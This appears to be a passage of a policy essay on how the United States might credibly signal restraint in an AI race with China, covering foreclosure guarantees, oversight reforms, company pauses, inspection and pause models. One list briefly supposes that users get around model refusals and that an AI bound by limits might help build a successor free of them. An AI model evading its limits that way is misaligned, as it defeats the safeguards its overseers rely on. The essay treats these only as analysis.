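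Good behaviour reveals least about a state's intentions when that state's power is growing. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with institutions led by the United States. Yoder notes that China had good reason to cooperate whatever its long-term aims, because doing so let its economy keep growing without provoking opposition. American officials could therefore learn little about those aims from its cooperation. In AI, each government can see the other as the rising power, so each has reason to discount the other's restraint.

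### Taking the option away

A state could instead offer what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action after which it would find it extremely difficult or impossible to threaten its rivals' survival. Tying hands only penalizes aggression, so a rival might still worry that the leading country will grow too strong for the penalties to deter it, or elect a more aggressive president. A rival that was sure of a foreclosure guarantee would not have to worry about either.

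For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities it would need to overpower another country, such as designing radically new weapons. It could also build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when the government asks. Patell and Guest list several reasons why neither is possible yet:

- Developers cannot reliably make a model refuse, and users keep finding ways around its limits.
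- The rival would have to confirm that the known systems comply and also that there are no secret ones, which could mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States.
- An AI that did only harmless research could still make discoveries that were useful for weapons.
- An AI that obeyed the limits might help to build a successor that didn't.

Engineers might try to make a guarantee complete by having every AI system pass its limits on to the next. That would be dangerous because people may need to correct an AI's goals later, and a mistake that nobody could remove would be worse than no guarantee. A complete guarantee is therefore a distant goal, but partial ones could still make an attack harder.

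### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest propose a package of measures that the United States could begin soon, plus three more speculative ones. The first group includes hardware limits, although the technology may take several years.

| Measure | When it could start | How it might reassure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitments and regular diplomacy | Now | Puts America's reputation at stake and shows whether its aims are changing | Talk is cheap |
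| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | Now | Developers train models not to help overpower other states | Training sometimes fails, and the owner can undo it |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Now | Rivals can study how these people have behaved | People change, and others may replace them |
| Stronger checks by Congress | After new laws | Makes a secret or sudden attack harder | Loopholes |
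| Limits built into AI chips | Perhaps in several years | Keeps certain abilities out of AI systems | Ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| Assets held by a third party | Speculative | The United States forfeits them if it attacks | Nobody knows how much would be enough |
| Weapons that fire only in defence | Speculative | Rules out a first strike with those weapons | Either side might deceive them |
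| Automatic penalties for a first strike | Speculative | Disables important American systems | A false alarm could be disastrous |

The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the United Nations Charter, so a developer could add that principle to its model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave, and train its models to follow it. Government agencies could also audit any change and let only a few people use versions without this limit. These measures would not stop a determined president, but they would slow the process down and make sure other people saw what was happening.

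Congress could make it harder for a president to launch an AI-assisted first strike alone, but the wording of the law would matter. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert operations might also escape prior review by the full congressional intelligence committees. The president must normally tell the committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight congressional leaders or report it afterwards.

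Some of these reforms could alarm the countries they were meant to reassure. The Pentagon protects its most secret weapons through special access programmes. Closer oversight of any programmes that involve AI would signal restraint, but a foreign intelligence officer might also conclude that the United States was about to have AI weapons. Published capability evaluations create the same problem.

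The speculative measures would give the United States more to lose by attacking a rival. It could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a United States with powerful AI might not be hurt by losing the chips, or might take them back by force, but it would at least have to move against the host and the rival at the same time.

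A weapon that can fire only in defence has to detect an attack, and each government would have an incentive to propose a test for attacks that it secretly knew how to fool. Governments could agree more easily on a simpler rule, such as requiring missiles to disable themselves on entering another country's airspace, because each missile would only have to track its own location.

An automatic penalty might cut the power to military data centres when sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule: a complaint of serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Diplomats had time to stop that process if the complaint was wrong, but a country that accidentally switched off its own defences might not have time to correct the mistake.

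Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the speculative measures today, and they are not sure that it should. They also expect any single near-term measure to be inadequate. Their case for combining several is that a rival does not need complete reassurance. In the model, it holds back as long as

p × V ≤ c

where p is the chance that the leader will dominate it, V is what it would lose if that happened, and c is the cost of a war now. If V is 200 and c is 20, the rival attacks only if it puts the chance above 10 per cent. Measures that lowered its estimate from 15 to 8 per cent would be enough, even though the rival would still be suspicious. This is a good argument for modest steps, but nobody has measured how far any of them would lower a real government's estimate.

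### Does a company's pause count for its country?

Companies build the leading American models, and CSET warns that these companies' interests may differ from their home country's. One of CSET's examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET interprets the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that followed ChatGPT's release, and classifies what Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost.

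Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is reasonable evidence of the company's restraint, because a company that cared only about winning customers would have released it sooner. Since the US government gave up nothing, the delay is poor evidence of restraint by the United States.

A company can also abandon a voluntary pledge. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, its revised safety policy promised only to match its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". That may be a sound reason, but it also shows how little a voluntary pledge constrains a company once competition gets tougher.

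A foreign government may treat a company's abilities as its home country's without assuming that the country shares the company's restraint. This is often sensible. A government can buy a powerful model from a company that has no wish to fight anyone, and the Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for military AI. But a company's promise to be careful does not bind the government or its other suppliers.

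Recent American policy gives foreigners evidence both for and against seeing its safety measures as restraint. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that asked companies to submit models for 30 days of voluntary safety testing before release. Later that month, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a limited group, reportedly because the government had asked it to. A rival could fairly give the government some credit for that. But a directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A Chinese reader could conclude that the American government welcomes limits on the public's use of AI but not on its own use.

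CSET suggests that commitments become more credible when companies and officials give compatible messages. A foreign government would have most reason to credit the United States with restraint if American officials had ordered a pause, applied it to military projects and given themselves something to lose by lifting it early. OpenAI and Anthropic made the decisions to pause in August and September 2026 themselves, so the U.S. government gets little credit for them.

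### Inspection and secrets

A rival also has to know whether the pause is real. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities that inspectors can find and watch, but civilian and military AI are often mixed together and may work in exactly the same way. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to a country's economic and military secrets.

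Suppose an American data centre uses the same chips to translate contracts for a shipping company and plan missile strikes for the navy. A Chinese inspector wants to confirm that nobody there is training a new model. The electricity bill alone would not be enough to confirm this, because running old models also uses power. If the Americans open the computer logs, the inspector may learn how the navy chooses its targets and how the company trains its models. The country ahead in AI has more valuable methods to hide, while the other may worry more about revealing how far behind it is.

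Vaynman and Volpe propose making AI's military uses recognisable rather than trying to control AI as a whole. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree to make military systems visibly different, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products and could keep non-compliant ones out of valuable markets. In Jervis's terms, the cartel would create the distinction between offensive and defensive arms that AI lacks.

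The plan would not verify a pause, since a company could keep improving a model correctly labelled as civilian. Membership would also be a problem. If American companies and their allies set the standards first, Chinese newspapers could repeat their complaint about Amodei's plan, that outsiders were expected to follow rules they had not helped to write. If China belonged from the start, its companies and officials would have a stake in the rules, but many Americans expect its government to cheat.

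### Getting through the race without slowing it

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an approach that depends much less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win or slow the race to artificial general intelligence. The strategy draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

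Resilience gives a country less reason to attack early, even if its rival is lying, because the country can survive the worst the rival's AI might do. In Patell and Guest's model, resilience reduces V, the loss from domination. If China protected its command systems well enough to cut its V from 200 to 80, it would tolerate a 25 per cent chance of American aggression before attacking, instead of 10 per cent.

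China would have to build its own resilience. American resilience makes Americans safer, but it could make some Chinese officials more nervous. A system that counters a rival's AI weapons can look as threatening as a missile shield, so under the Rideout strategy the difficulty is proving that a system is purely defensive instead of proving that a pause is sincere. The strategy also does little about accidents, which are the main reason for proposing a pause.

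### Three kinds of pause

We can now compare different pauses by applying the separating condition to invented numbers. Suppose this time that the rival cannot stop the leader by force. If it distrusts the leader, it takes countermeasures, such as withholding minerals, which cost the leader 20. Any pause costs the leader 15 in lost business. A decisive advantage is still worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and the leader has a 30 per cent chance of getting it if nobody pauses.

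| What happens | Leader's chance of a decisive advantage | Cost to a restrained leader | Cost to an aggressive leader | Which leader would agree to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses alone and loses ground | 20% | 15 | 25 | Only the restrained one |
| The leader stops releasing models but keeps training | 30% | 15 | 15 | Both |
| Both countries pause | 30% | 15 | 15 | Both |
| The leader pauses alone and tightens chip controls | 28% | 15 | 17 | Both |

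A unilateral pause can show good intentions if it uses up some of the lead. The restrained leader loses 15 by pausing but avoids countermeasures that would set it back 20. The aggressive leader would also give up a tenth of a prize worth 100, so it would lose 25 and would rather not pause. If the prize were worth only 40 to the aggressive leader, it would lose 19 and choose to pause too. The rival then couldn't tell the two apart. The rival must also be able to see that training has stopped. If the leader only delays its releases, it keeps its advantage, so either kind of leader would be willing to delay them.

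A mutual pause is weaker evidence of intentions because it leaves the leader in front. Yoder similarly concludes that arms control signals good intentions only if its terms favour the other side. A mutual pause can still be worthwhile because it reduces the danger of accidents and requires a sacrifice from both countries. Accepting inspections may be better evidence of intentions than the pause itself, because a government with a secret training programme risks much more by admitting inspectors than one with nothing to hide.

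Adding export controls to a unilateral pause restores most of the advantage that the leader gave up. The aggressive leader now loses 17 instead of 25, which is less than the 20 it gains from being trusted, so it will pause too. Amodei's proposal to slow down while restricting China's access to chips has this problem. A restrained government might want the same policies as an aggressive one, so a Chinese official can learn little from the pause about which kind of government Washington has.

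Export controls might make a Chinese pause easier to interpret. Yoder suggests that a country worried about a rising rival can practise limited containment however well the rival behaves. A hostile rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. American chip controls might work this way if they were steady and limited, but not if Washington tightened them after every Chinese advance or if China thought no amount of cooperation would stop them from expanding.

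A leading country that wants to keep its controls and still be believed could pause long enough to lose more of its lead than the controls help it regain. It could also keep the controls unchanged during the pause and announce beforehand what would lead it to change them. Either would be difficult for an American president who had promised to stay ahead.

### Does reassurance concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is for America's own benefit, in reply to the many Americans who would ask why their country should give up anything to calm a rival. A war with China would be extremely harmful to the United States even if it was likely to win, so it makes sense to give up something of less value to avoid one. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to give itself the best chance of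 winning a nuclear war.

The proposed concession is also narrow. The United States would promise not to threaten another country's survival, but could still lead in AI, compete for customers and defend its allies. If Fearon is right that AI will not let one nuclear power conquer another, the United States would be giving up an option it was never going to have. The narrowness also limits the benefit, because a Chinese government that mainly feared losing a war over Taiwan, or losing access to chips, would get little comfort from a promise not to threaten its survival.

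The objection is stronger against a pause. A lead in AI may protect the United States from other dangers, and a company that stops training cannot recover the lost months if China takes advantage of them. Another risk, which Patell and Guest accept, is that once the United States could bind itself convincingly, adversaries might pressure it to make promises it should refuse. They leave open how to prevent this.

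They also leave to future research how two countries might restrain themselves together. A joint commitment would answer part of the objection, because an American president could point to what China had given up in return. Chinese leaders would need to make the same argument to their own hawks. Each government would have to let the other check its AI systems, which may be the hardest concession for either to make.
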